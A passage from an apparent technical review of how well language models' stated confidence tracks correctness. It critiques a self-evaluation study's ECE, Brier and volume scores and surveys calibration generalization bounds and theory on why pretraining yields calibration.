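This is the region where the margin $\gamma-\tau-\tfrac12$ in Theorem 1 is positive. The theorem doesn't hold as stated, but the region can still be judged as a practical standard. It excludes lenient combinations, such as an accuracy threshold of 55% with a calibration tolerance of 30 points.

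Within the region, a category contributes only if $a-e>\tfrac12$. Its contribution is then

$$\frac{(a-e-\frac12)^2}{2},$$

apart from any constant used to rescale the whole volume. Accuracy must exceed one half by more than the calibration error. A category with 62% accuracy and 90% average confidence has an error of 0.28 and adds nothing. At the same confidence, accuracy would have to exceed 70% before the category added anything at all.

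This score ranks the models very differently from the calibration error. JiuZhang had the lowest reported ECE of the thirteen models but hardly any positive-margin volume.

| Model | Reported ECE | Positive-margin score |
|---|---|---|
| JiuZhang3.0-7B | 0.199 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.260 | 0.209 |

Woo's essay had summed up JiuZhang's position as "My confidence is honest". The revision treats JiuZhang's low ECE as misleading and cites the reversal as evidence that the new score detects something ECE misses.

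### Confidence that barely tracks success

Woo and colleagues compared each model's average stated confidence when its choice matched the jury's with its average when the choice didn't match. This comparison gave the study's most informative result, and it doesn't require either score. The mean difference was 0.005, or half a percentage point. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the difference was negative, meaning the model was more confident on average when it disagreed with the jury.

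If confidence were unrelated to success, about 26 of the 52 differences should be negative. Fair coin tosses would produce 21 or fewer about 11% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide because the models answered the same questions, so the 52 comparisons are not independent. Still, it gives little reason to think that stated confidence carried much information about these choices.

The volume scores cannot detect this failure because they use only the average confidence in each category. An example in an appendix to the revision unintentionally shows this. It compares two models with 65% accuracy, one that states 65% confidence and one that states 99%. The calibration condition correctly accepts the first and rejects the second. But if the first model states 65% for every answer, it is no more informative than the constant model in section 1. The appendix still describes the score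 as a measure of discrimination.

### Do averages explain the reversal?

Woo and colleagues attribute JiuZhang's low ECE to averaging, which can hide errors that cancel out. The algebra example at the end of the previous section showed that this can happen.

The ECE column appears to use a different definition of ECE from the one in Section 1. Section 1 grouped answers by confidence, whereas the paper's appendices group them by subject and define ECE as the weighted average of the category calibration errors. JiuZhang's category errors averaged 0.169 on Math-360, 0.309 on TruthfulQA, 0.149 on CommonsenseQA and 0.169 on MATH-500. The mean of these four numbers is 0.199, the figure given for JiuZhang in the ECE column.

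The category error takes the absolute value in each category before averaging, so errors can cancel within a category but not across categories. For example, overconfidence in algebra cannot offset underconfidence in geometry. Elsewhere, the revision criticizes ECE for letting errors in different subjects cancel. That criticism applies to ordinary binned ECE but not to the category error in the revision's own results.

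JiuZhang's ordinary binned ECE can also be estimated easily if each binYields one cluster, because nearly all of its confidences fell into two clusters. It stated a confidence near 0.50 in 53.9% of its predictions, and 49.4% of those were right. It stated a confidence near 0.985 in another 44.3%, and 58.3% of those were right.

| Confidence | Share of predictions | Accuracy | Contribution to binned ECE | Contribution to Brier score |
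|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.494 | 0.003 | 0.135 |
| About 0.985 | 44.3% | 0.583 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| Other | 1.8% | unknown | 0 to 0.018 | 0 to 0.018 |
| Total | 100% | about 0.53 | 0.181 to 0.199 | 0.314 to 0.332 |

The binned ECE is between 0.181 and 0.199, and the category errors, weighted by number of questions, average 0.190. Grouping by confidence therefore doesn't reveal a large error that the category averages had hidden. The errors in the two clusters don't cancel either, because JiuZhang was slightly overconfident in the first and grossly overconfident in the second. Errors may partly cancel within some categories, but that can't explain the low overall figure.

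JiuZhang's ECE was low, at nearly 0.2, because it stated 50% confidence in more than half of its predictions and was right about half the time on those, so they were well calibrated. Its confidence in the remaining predictions was off by about 40 points. Most of the other models stated high confidence throughout, so their average error was larger.

JiuZhang's confidence was slightly informative. Treating each cluster as a single confidence level gives an AUROC of about 0.54. Average confidence was about 0.04 higher for right choices than for wrong ones, roughly eight times the mean difference in the study. These figures pool data from the four datasets, so differences between datasets may account for part of the effect. The practical value is tiny in any case. Correcting the two confidence levels to 49.4% and 58.3% would give a Brier score of 0.247 on these predictions, compared with 0.249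 for reporting their overall accuracy every time.

### An impossible Brier score

The revision also reports a Brier score of 0.049 for JiuZhang, which is impossible if the score is computed answer by answer, as in section 1. A confidence of 0.50 has a squared error of 0.25 whether the choice is right or wrong, so the first cluster contributes 0.135, nearly three times the reported total. The remaining answers can only add to that.

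Summed over the clusters, JiuZhang's answer-level score is at least 0.314. This is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time, because the penalty for being wrong at 98.5% confidence is close to 1. A reader who relied on the 0.049 would wrongly conclude that JiuZhang's confidence was excellent.

The 0.049 figure was probably computed from category averages too. Squaring JiuZhang's average error on each dataset and taking the mean gives 0.044. Squaring each category's error before averaging can only raise this, so 0.049 is about what we would expect. The mean squared category error is a legitimate quantity, but it isn't the Brier score, and it isn't a proper loss for individual answers, since a model can bring it to zero by reporting its average accuracy in each subject.

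### How much is near-chance accuracy?

If cancelling doesn't explain the reversal, accuracy is the obvious candidate. JiuZhang matched the jury on 56.1% of Math-360, 45.4% of TruthfulQA, 53.3% of CommonsenseQA and 53.4% of MATH-500. A category at 53% accuracy could qualify for the positive-margin score only if its calibration error were below 3 points. Even with no calibration error, it would add little to the score, because the contribution depends on the square of how far accuracy exceeds 50%. A perfectly calibrated category at 62% would add sixteen times as much as one at 53%.

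If JiuZhang and s1.1-7B were both perfectly calibrated in every category, and each category had the model's average accuracy on its dataset, accuracy alone would make s1.1-7B's score about eleven times JiuZhang's. But categories differ, and chance variation in small ones helps the weaker model more. Allowing for that lowers the ratio to roughly four. The published positive-margin scores were 0.142 for s1.1-7B and 0.019 for JiuZhang, a ratio of 7.5.

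That is well within the range that differences in accuracy alone could produce. Calibration may still have played a part, since the score depends on both accuracy and calibration error in each category. But a low positive-margin score is not evidence that a model's confidence is especially poorly calibrated. For example, a model that chose at random and always reported 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and, with enough questions, would score zero.

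A score of zero is reasonable for some purposes. A model that picks at random between two solutions is useless to someone who wants the better one, even if its confidence correctly reflects the guessing. But it is misleading to treat the score as a correction to ECE, because the two measure different things. JiuZhang's change of rank is what one would expect from a model that often guessed and whose confidence often reflected this.

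Accuracy in the study was often near chance. In the original results, the eleven smaller models matched the jury on between 49.5% and 62.2% of the questions, averaged over three datasets. With average confidence around 90%, a typical category fell far short of qualifying. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* could therefore do little to compare calibration among models that were good at the underlying choice.

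### Doubtful labels and small categories

Some of the low accuracy may come from the jury, which settles disagreements between judges by majority vote, although the majority can be wrong. In the original analysis of Math-360, the models agreed with Nova Premier on an average of 61% of the questions, with DeepSeek-R1 on 55% and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 53%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B agreed with Nova Premier on 75% and with Claude on only 43%. If both figures cover the same questions, the two judges disagreed on at least 32% of them.

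Errors in the labels push measured accuracy towards one half. If a fraction $f$ of the labels were wrong at random, a true accuracy of $a$ would appear as

$$\tfrac12+(1-2f)\left(a-\tfrac12\right).$$

With 20% of the labels wrong, a model that chose well 80% of the time would appear to do so 68% of the time. If its confidence were 90%, its category would no longer count toward the positive-margin score. Label errors can therefore make a model appear to have poor judgement and to be overconfident.

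Woo and colleagues checked this in two ways. They repeated the analysis on the questions where all three judges agreed, which removes the most contested labels but leaves fewer questions in each category. They also flipped labels at random, and with 30% flipped, the score of s1.1-7B fell from 0.142 to 0.059.

After 30% of the labels are flipped, even a perfect chooser would be expected to match only 70% of them. With s1.1-7B's average confidence of around 90%, such a chooser should score almost nothing. Yet s1.1-7B, which was far from perfect even before the flips, kept more than a third of its score. The most likely explanation is luck in small categories.

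Someone who guesses needs only a little luck to get a positive-margin score above zero. In a category of 24 questions, they have about a 3% chance of getting 17 or more right, an accuracy of at least 71%. Over ten such categories, the chance of doing this at least once is about 28%. With exactly 17 right, the category adds to the score if their average confidence was between 50% and 91%. Because the score never goes below zero, unlucky categories don't offset lucky ones. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore mean little without an estimate of the sampling error.

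The same problem affects the calibration errors. If a model's true accuracy in a category is 50% and it always reports 50%, its measured error on 24 questions will still average about 0.08. That is a substantial part of JiuZhang's 0.149 on CommonsenseQA, but far too little to explain its 0.309 on TruthfulQA.

Woo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over categories can obscure how a model assesses single questions. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other kinds of task or models of very different sizes, and that their comparison of training methods is observational. JiuZhang and s1.1-7B differ in much more than their training, so the study can't show that a particular technique caused the difference in their scores. A table of accuracy and average confidence by subject is still useful for finding where a model is weak, and adding a new subject leaves the existing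 entries unchanged. But Woo and colleagues go further in the appendix, concluding that "reliable, generalizable self-evaluation remains largely unattained in current LLMs". Their evidence is the tiny confidence gap in thirteen fairly small models, and the volume scores add hardly anything.

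## Bounds on calibration error for a whole class of models

The category counts came with no valid guarantee for new questions. Such guarantees exist for probabilistic predictors, and the oldest predate language models. In the early 1990s, Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire asked when a learner can recover probabilities from yes/no labels alone. Each input $x$ has an unknown chance $p(x)$ of label 1, and the learner has to find a function close to $p$. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues completed the answer in 1997 by showing that, if $p$ belongs to a known class, a learner can succeed for every distribution of inputs exactly when the class has finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin.

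The Brier score shows why labels are enough. As in section 1, its expected value on an input is $p(1-p)$ plus the squared distance between the prediction $f(x)$ and $p(x)$. The first term is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the best expected score is the nearest to $p$. Suppose the sample is large enough that every predictor's average score lies within $\eta$ of its true value. The predictor with the lowest sample score then has $\mathbb{E}(f-p)^2\le2\eta$, and its ECE is at most $\sqrt{2\eta}$, which is 0.1 for $\eta=0.005$.

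This argument fails if $p$ is outside the class. If the true chance is 0.7 on every question and the class contains only the constants 0.5 and 0.9, the ECE will be 0.2 however much data the learner gets, even though the class has tiny capacity. The assumption that the class contains $p$ is especially strong for self-assessment. When the input includes both the question and the model's answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so $p(x)$ is 0 or 1. A class that contains $p$ then contains a perfect detector of wrong answers. Calibration requires far less, which is a reason to bound calibration error directly.

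### Uniform convergence of smooth calibration error

Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error and its relationship with functional gradient*, proved such a bound without assuming anything about $p$. Write $\widehat{\mathrm{smCE}}(f)$ for the smooth calibration error on $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

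$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{smCE}}(f)+C_1(\log 2n)^2\,\mathcal R_{2n}(\mathcal F)+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal R_{2n}$ is the Rademacher complexity on $2n$ inputs, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unspecified constants. A second version replaces the Rademacher term with

$$\inf_{\epsilon\ge0}\left\{8\epsilon+24\int_\epsilon^1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{n}}\,ds\right\}.$$

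The covering number $N(s)$ is the smallest number of predictors such that every member of the class lies within $s$ of one of them on every input. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples, this term can be as large as 0.63, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the gap shrinks than for certifying a particular predictor.

The proof starts from the fact that, on a given sample, only the test function's values at the $n$ confidences matter. Call these values $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$. Computing the smooth calibration error means choosing them between $-1$ and $1$ to maximise

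$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\omega_i(z_i-c_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad|\omega_i-\omega_j|\le|c_i-c_j|.$$

The best values depend on the whole sample, so the terms of the sum are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. But replacing one example changes the maximum by at most $2/n$, so a related inequality for such stable quantities applies instead. Futami and Nitanda then compare the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Randomly swapping examples between the two doesn't change the average gap, so the gap can be large only if some predictor in the class fits the random swaps.

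Finally, they replace the class with a finite cover. This works because two predictors that never differ by more than $s$ have smooth calibration errors that differ by at most $2s$. ECE lacks this property. In the example from section 1, it jumped by 0.49 when the predictions changed by 0.01.

The bound does not grow with the richness of the test functions, even though each predictor has its own worst one, because Futami and Nitanda keep the maximisation over $\omega$ inside the quantity they compare. Their cover therefore only has to range over predictors. A rough count shows that covering the test functions too would add little. One can cover the predictors and the test functions separately and combine the two covers, so the logarithms of the covering numbers add. Because the test functions vary slowly and take only a single number between 0 and 1 as input, they contribute a constant divided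 by $\sqrt n$, whatever the class of predictors.

The theorem covers only binary labels, which is enough here because grades are binary. It also requires that the labels not depend on the predictor, which is a more serious restriction. Fitting a confidence estimator to a model's existing answers meets this requirement. If training also changes the answers, each setting of the weights produces its own grades, and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands.

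### Learners with a low training error

The bound limits how much calibration can worsen on new data, but a predictor may already be badly calibrated on the training data. Futami and Nitanda therefore also study when training makes the calibration error on that data small, for three kinds of learner.

Gradient boosting builds a predictor by adding decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. If the trees are at least as deep as the number of input features, the best of the first $T$ rounds has a training error of order $1/T$. But trees of depth $m$ can have $2^m$ leaves, and the capacity term grows like $\sqrt{2^m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the sample size. With 20 features, trees this deep can have about a million leaves, so the sample must be far larger than a million to keep this term small. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated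 in practice, which their theorem doesn't explain.

Kernel boosting adds smooth functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs. Longer training reduces the error on the training data but enlarges the set of functions the learner can reach. When these two effects are balanced, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ examples. Very wide two-layer networks behave similarly, and a suitable width and step size lowers the number of examples needed to about $1/\epsilon^2$.

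For kernel boosting and the networks, the proof assumes that some function separates the two labels in the training data by a fixed margin. Under this assumption the classification error also falls to $\epsilon$, so the inputs determine the labels almost completely. Calibration is easy in this case, because confidences near 0 and 1 are correct. Confidence estimates matter most when the labels are harder to predict.

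### Bounds that depend on the learning algorithm

Uniform convergence allows for the worst predictor in the class, even if the algorithm would never choose it. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, instead measure how much the outcome of training reveals about the training sample. Imagine $n$ pairs of examples, with a coin toss deciding which member of each pair goes into the training set and which into the test set. Let $I$ be the information that the gap between training and test ECE carries about the tosses. With $B$ bins, the expected gap is at most

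$$\sqrt{\frac{8(I+B\ln2)}{n}}.$$

They tested a bound of this form on image classifiers after recalibrating them with their own training data. For handwritten digits, with 4,000 examples and 15 bins, the bound was 0.1444 and the measured gap was 0.0058. Setting $I=0$ in the formula gives 0.1442, so nearly all of the bound came from the number of bins. The usual method, recalibration on 100 separate examples, had a much larger bound of 0.85. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, reusing the training data also reduced the bound, from 1.46 to 0.087, but the measured gap rose from 0.014 to 0.020 for the network trained in the standard way.

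PAC-Bayes theory measures how far learning moves from a starting point. The theorist fixes a probability distribution over predictors, the prior, before seeing the data. Learning produces another distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures its distance from the prior. Fujisawa and Futami (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification*, derived a bound on the ECE gap that, with its free parameter at the best value, is

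$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+B\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The same formula holds for a post-processing map fitted to separate data. The divergence is then usually much smaller, because the map has few parameters and the prior can be chosen using everything learned from the original training set. Even so, with a divergence of 2, five bins, 200 answers and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.82.

A small gap also doesn't help if the map doesn't improve calibration. Fujisawa and Futami recalibrated the image classifier AlexNet, whose ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.255. A flexible method based on Gaussian processes left it at 0.255, with or without their PAC-Bayes penalty. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced it to 0.022.

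*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, November 2026) extends the information-theoretic approach to multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups at once. It bounds the expected difference between validation and training error by $2\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ now measures how much information the predictions carry about the coin tosses. The number of subgroups doesn't appear in the bound, although it can matter in a two-sided comparison with the whole population. For a large image model, Futami and Fujisawa could only estimate the bound from repeated training runs, and the estimate was far above the measured gap.

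### Three predictors of different sizes

The 2026 work also connects information back to capacity. For binned multicalibration and a class of pseudo-dimension $d$, the expected gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log\{en(B+n)/d\}}{n}}+\frac1n.$$

Pseudo-dimension is the limit of the fat-shattering dimension as the margin goes to zero. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) restates the textbook theorems that bound covering numbers in terms of pseudo-dimension and then use those bounds to prove uniform convergence. The resulting bound scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the pseudo-dimension and $n$ is the sample size.

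| Predictor | Parameters | Graded answers | $\sqrt{d/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration map | 2 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Linear probe | about 4,000 | 50,000 | 0.28 |
| Whole language model | 7 billion | 50,000 | 374 |

The recalibration map multiplies the log-odds of the model's confidence by one fitted number, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. A linear probe does the same with a weighted sum of a few thousand activations inside the model. For both, the number of parameters is a fair measure of dimension. Including the logarithm, which the table omits, raises the first two values to about 0.33 and 1.07 with ten bins, before any constant. A probe of this size may generalise well, but this bound doesn't establish that. Someone with 50,000 graded answers would do better to set some aside for testing.

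For the whole language model, the square root is 374, so the bound rules out no possible calibration error. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take 700 billion graded answers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and many PAC-Bayes bounds on weights share this problem. It uses a bound on the choice of prompt instead.

The trouble is that $d$ covers every function the weights could compute, including those that memorise all 50,000 grades. If training ended before anyone collected the answers, the model is a single fixed predictor and, as in section 1, capacity is irrelevant. If someone fine-tunes the model on the graded answers, the relevant capacity is that of the functions fine-tuning can reach, and we can't tell that from the number of weights.

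### Counting bits instead of weights

Compression gives a better measure. Suppose a file of $k$ bits is enough to reconstruct a predictor. Give that predictor a share $2^{-k}$ of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. With a suitable code the shares add up to at most $\delta$, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap, for a loss between 0 and 1, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

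The number of parameters no longer appears. A billion weights are harmless if they compress well.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, working with models of more than 800 million parameters. They counted each document as one data point, which left few data points per parameter, so they had to compress the models extremely. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. This later paper counted each token as a data point instead and extended the bounds to models of 70 billion parameters.

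Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token bound. They consider models with 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters has 140 billion data points instead of 50,000. If each parameter takes $b$ bits, the complexity per token is about

$$\mathcal C=\frac{b\ln2}{20},$$

or roughly 0.1 for $b=3$. The largest term in the bound is $\mathcal C$ times the log loss of random guessing, which is about 11 nats (units of natural logarithm) for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Other terms cover the variation of the loss, the rounding of the weights and a small adjustment that keeps every token's probability above zero. In a typical case they add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the true loss is about 3.8, well below the 11 of random guessing.

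Work since then has moved from pretraining to later stages. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on tasks with checkable answers. The work closest to calibration is *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), in which Lamb, Torr and Rudner fine-tuned five safety models of up to 8 billion parameters to judge whether responses are safe, and bounded the Brier score of the models' probabilities.

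Their most compact method changes an 8-billion-parameter model so little that 80 bits can describe the adaptation. By the formula above, those bits add about 0.2 to the error bound with 792 examples and about 0.01 with 300,567. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices, needed at least 800,000 bits on the larger dataset, and its bounds were too loose to rule out any value. On that dataset, the compact method's error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. Across the models and datasets, the length of the description affected the bound more than the size of the underlying model did.

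### From a bound on loss to a bound on calibration

A low Brier score limits miscalibration, because the squared ECE cannot exceed the expected score. But a guaranteed score of 0.16 only ensures that ECE is at most 0.40. The score also depends on how informative the confidences are, so models with equal scores can differ widely in calibration. The constant model from section 1 had a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of zero. The two-level model from the same example is right on 90% of one group of answers and 40% of the other. If it reports 65.5% confidence on the first group and 64.5% on the second, its Brier score is also 0.21, but its ECE is about 0.245.

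Separating these cases also requires a lower bound on the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. If the model's loss is close to that minimum, little miscalibration can remain, as the next section discusses. Lamb and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration and resolution parts, but their guarantee covers only the total.

For the log-loss bounds on language models, the corresponding unknown is how unpredictable text itself is. If someone knew this and could show that a model's loss was within $k$ nats of the best possible, then by Pinsker's inequality the model's probability for any set of next tokens would be off by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$ on average. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.05 would require $k=0.005$. The 1.8 nats in Finzi and colleagues' example allow an average error of 0.95, and those 1.8 nats cover only the gap between training and true loss,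 not the gap between the training loss and the optimum.

Even a much tighter bound of this kind would concern next-token predictions in contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of what a model generates may matter more. Self-assessment concerns whether an answer is correct, on questions that may look nothing like the training text. A theorem about that would need graded answers, and testing the model directly on those answers usually gives a stronger result. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) bounds the calibration error of a single classifier from a finite dataset, provided that the classifier's accuracy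 doesn't fluctuate too much as confidence changes. It also shows how to modify any classifier slightly so that a bound holds without this condition.

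## Why pretraining can produce calibration without aiming at it

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is nearly calibrated exactly when the best simple recalibration would barely reduce its loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, and used it to explain why a model trained only to predict the next token can have well-calibrated sampled confidence.

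### The post-processing gap

Take a predictor with confidence $c$ and outcome $z$, as in section 1. Consider all post-processing maps that change $c$ to $c+\eta(c)$, where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the most that any such map can take off the expected Brier score:

$$\mathrm{pGap}=\mathbb{E}(z-c)^2-\inf_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl(z-c-\eta(c)\bigr)^2.$$

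Błasiok and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\le\mathrm{pGap}\le2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

If no map lowers the Brier score by more than 0.0025, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. If the error is 0.05, the best map lowers the Brier score by between 0.0025 and 0.10.

Both ends of this range occur. The model that always reports 70% on questions where it is right 40% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.30. Changing its report to 40% lowers the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24, so the gap is 0.09, the square of the error. The predictor from section 1 with the values 0.49 and 0.51 is at the other end, with an error of 0.0049. A 1-Lipschitz shift can move its two predictions only as far as 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0097, just under twice the error.

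The proof starts by expanding the square:

$$\mathbb{E}(z-c-\eta)^2=\mathbb{E}(z-c)^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(c)(z-c)]+\mathbb{E}\,\eta(c)^2.$$

The expectation in the middle is at most smCE and the last term is never negative, so no map can save more than 2 smCE. For the other inequality, take any test function $w$ from the definition of smCE, let $\beta=\mathbb{E}[w(c)(z-c)]$, and shift each confidence by $\beta w(c)$. By the same expansion, this saves at least $2\beta^2-\beta^2=\beta^2$. If a shifted confidence falls outside $[0,1]$, moving it to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to the outcome. The inequality follows because we can choose $w$ to make $\beta$ as close to smCE as we like.

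A similar theorem holds for log loss, with shifts of up to 4 in the log-odds. If those shifts can reduce the loss by at most $\Delta$ nats, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, which is 0.05 for $\Delta=0.005$. In section 4, the 0.005 nats was the gap between a model's loss and that of the best possible predictor, which nobody knows for real text. Here it is the most that recalibrating the model could reduce its loss, and a tester can estimate that from graded answers.

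### When training closes the gap

Minimising a proper loss doesn't always close the gap. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to an input $x$. In their example the two labels are equally common. For label 0, $x$ is uniform between −3 and 1, and for label 1 it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true chance of label 1 is then 50% everywhere between −1 and 1, where half of the inputs lie. But the logistic curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 19% to about 81% over that range. Flattening the curve in the middle would also make its predictions less confident at the ends, where confident predictions lower the loss.

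Whether the gap closes depends on whether the class contains recalibrated versions of its own members. Suppose a learner minimises the expected Brier score plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity, and post-processing any member of the class gives another member whose complexity is at most 1 higher. The gap is then at most $\lambda$, because otherwise the recalibrated predictor would have a lower penalised loss. With $\lambda=0.0025$, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. A richer class helps here, although it only loosened the guarantee in the uniform convergence bounds of section 4. The two results are compatible because this one concerns the expected loss and leaves out errors from a finite training sample.

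Nobody has proved that large neural networks meet these conditions. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a few extra layers can compute a simple post-processing map, so a well-trained deep network has probably already made any improvement such a map would bring. This would also explain why some older image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Their developers trained them until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. When models are pretrained on massive text datasets, the training loss and the loss on new text stay much closer.

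### Grouping answers by meaning

The loss of a language model concerns exact strings of tokens, while a reader wants to know whether the answer is right. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues use a function $B$ that puts every possible response to a question into a group, normally one group for each distinct meaning. If the model writes response $y$ to question $x$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of group $k$ is

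$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{y:\,B_x(y)=k}p(y\mid x).$$

The confidence $c$ is the probability of the most likely group of answers. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if that group contains the correct answer for a fraction $p$ of the questions with $c=p$. This is a form of B-calibration, the paper's general term for calibration after grouping. Once the samples are sorted by meaning, sampled confidence is an estimate of $c$.

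Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions for which $c$ is 70%. It could lower its log loss by making every response in the top group less likely on those questions. In general, one can pick a number $\tau(c)$ for each confidence level, multiply the probability of every response in the top group by $e^{\tau(c)}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bringing 70% down to 60% requires $e^{\tau(c)} = 0.643$ and lowers the log loss by 0.023 nats per answer.

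A model is locally loss-optimal with respect to these corrections if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its expected log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the model is B-confidence-calibrated, for any model, grouping and distribution of questions. The loss is convex in $\tau$, and its derivative at zero in the direction $\tau$ is $\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)(c-z)]$, where $z=1$ if the top group is correct. This derivative is zero for every $\tau$ only if accuracy equals $c$ at every confidence level.

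They also proved a quantitative version. If the best correction with $\tau$ between −4 and 4 would reduce the loss by $\Delta$ nats per answer, the ECE is at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. An ECE of 0.10 therefore means that some correction would reduce the loss by at least 0.02 nats per answer. That is small compared with a typical loss of about 2 nats per token, so the theorem alone gives little assurance that training will find the correction.

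### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can only make such a correction token by token, starting with the first. Let $h$ be the chance that a response will end in the top group if it continues from a particular token. The corrected probability of that token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token})\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau(c)}-1)\,h\bigr].$$

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with probability 0.7 and Sydney with probability 0.3, that it opens its response with one of three words, and that the correction should lower the probability of Canberra to 0.6.

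| First word | Original probability | Chance of ending at Canberra | Factor | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.43 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.30 |

The same rule then applies to the words after "The", and the total for Canberra comes to exactly 0.6.

To do this, the model needs its overall confidence $c$ before it writes anything, and $h$ at each token. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit on top of the model can do the remaining computation. The model needs a good forecast of its own answer, but it doesn't need the correct one. The researchers therefore expect calibration where a model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but in a long mathematics problem the model usually can't predict its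 final answer until it has done the working.

The whole explanation combines theorems with conjectures:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality | Proved |
| A small circuit can make the correction, given $c$ and $h$ | Proved |
| Training easily learns what such a circuit can compute | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unused | Conjectured, with a theorem for a related setting |
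| What holds on the pretraining data holds on each test dataset | Assumed |

The related theorem, by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu, Kalai and Nakkiran, concerns networks that reach the lowest possible loss within a family of a given size, and actual training is not guaranteed to reach that loss.

The assumption about test datasets matters because errors can cancel. A model could be overconfident about trivia and underconfident about arithmetic, yet calibrated on a mixture of the two. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that a correction may also depend on the kind of question. If a model can easily tell trivia from arithmetic, pretraining should remove both errors. One model could then be calibrated on several quite different datasets, as long as they resemble parts of its training data.

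### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). They prompted the models to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

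They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Where matching the text wasn't enough, another language model extracted the answers and grouped them by meaning. They then measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every test in which they answered directly. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and it made little difference whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Larger models are more accurate, but in these tests neither larger nor more accurate base models had better-calibrated sampled confidence.

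### What preference and reinforcement training change

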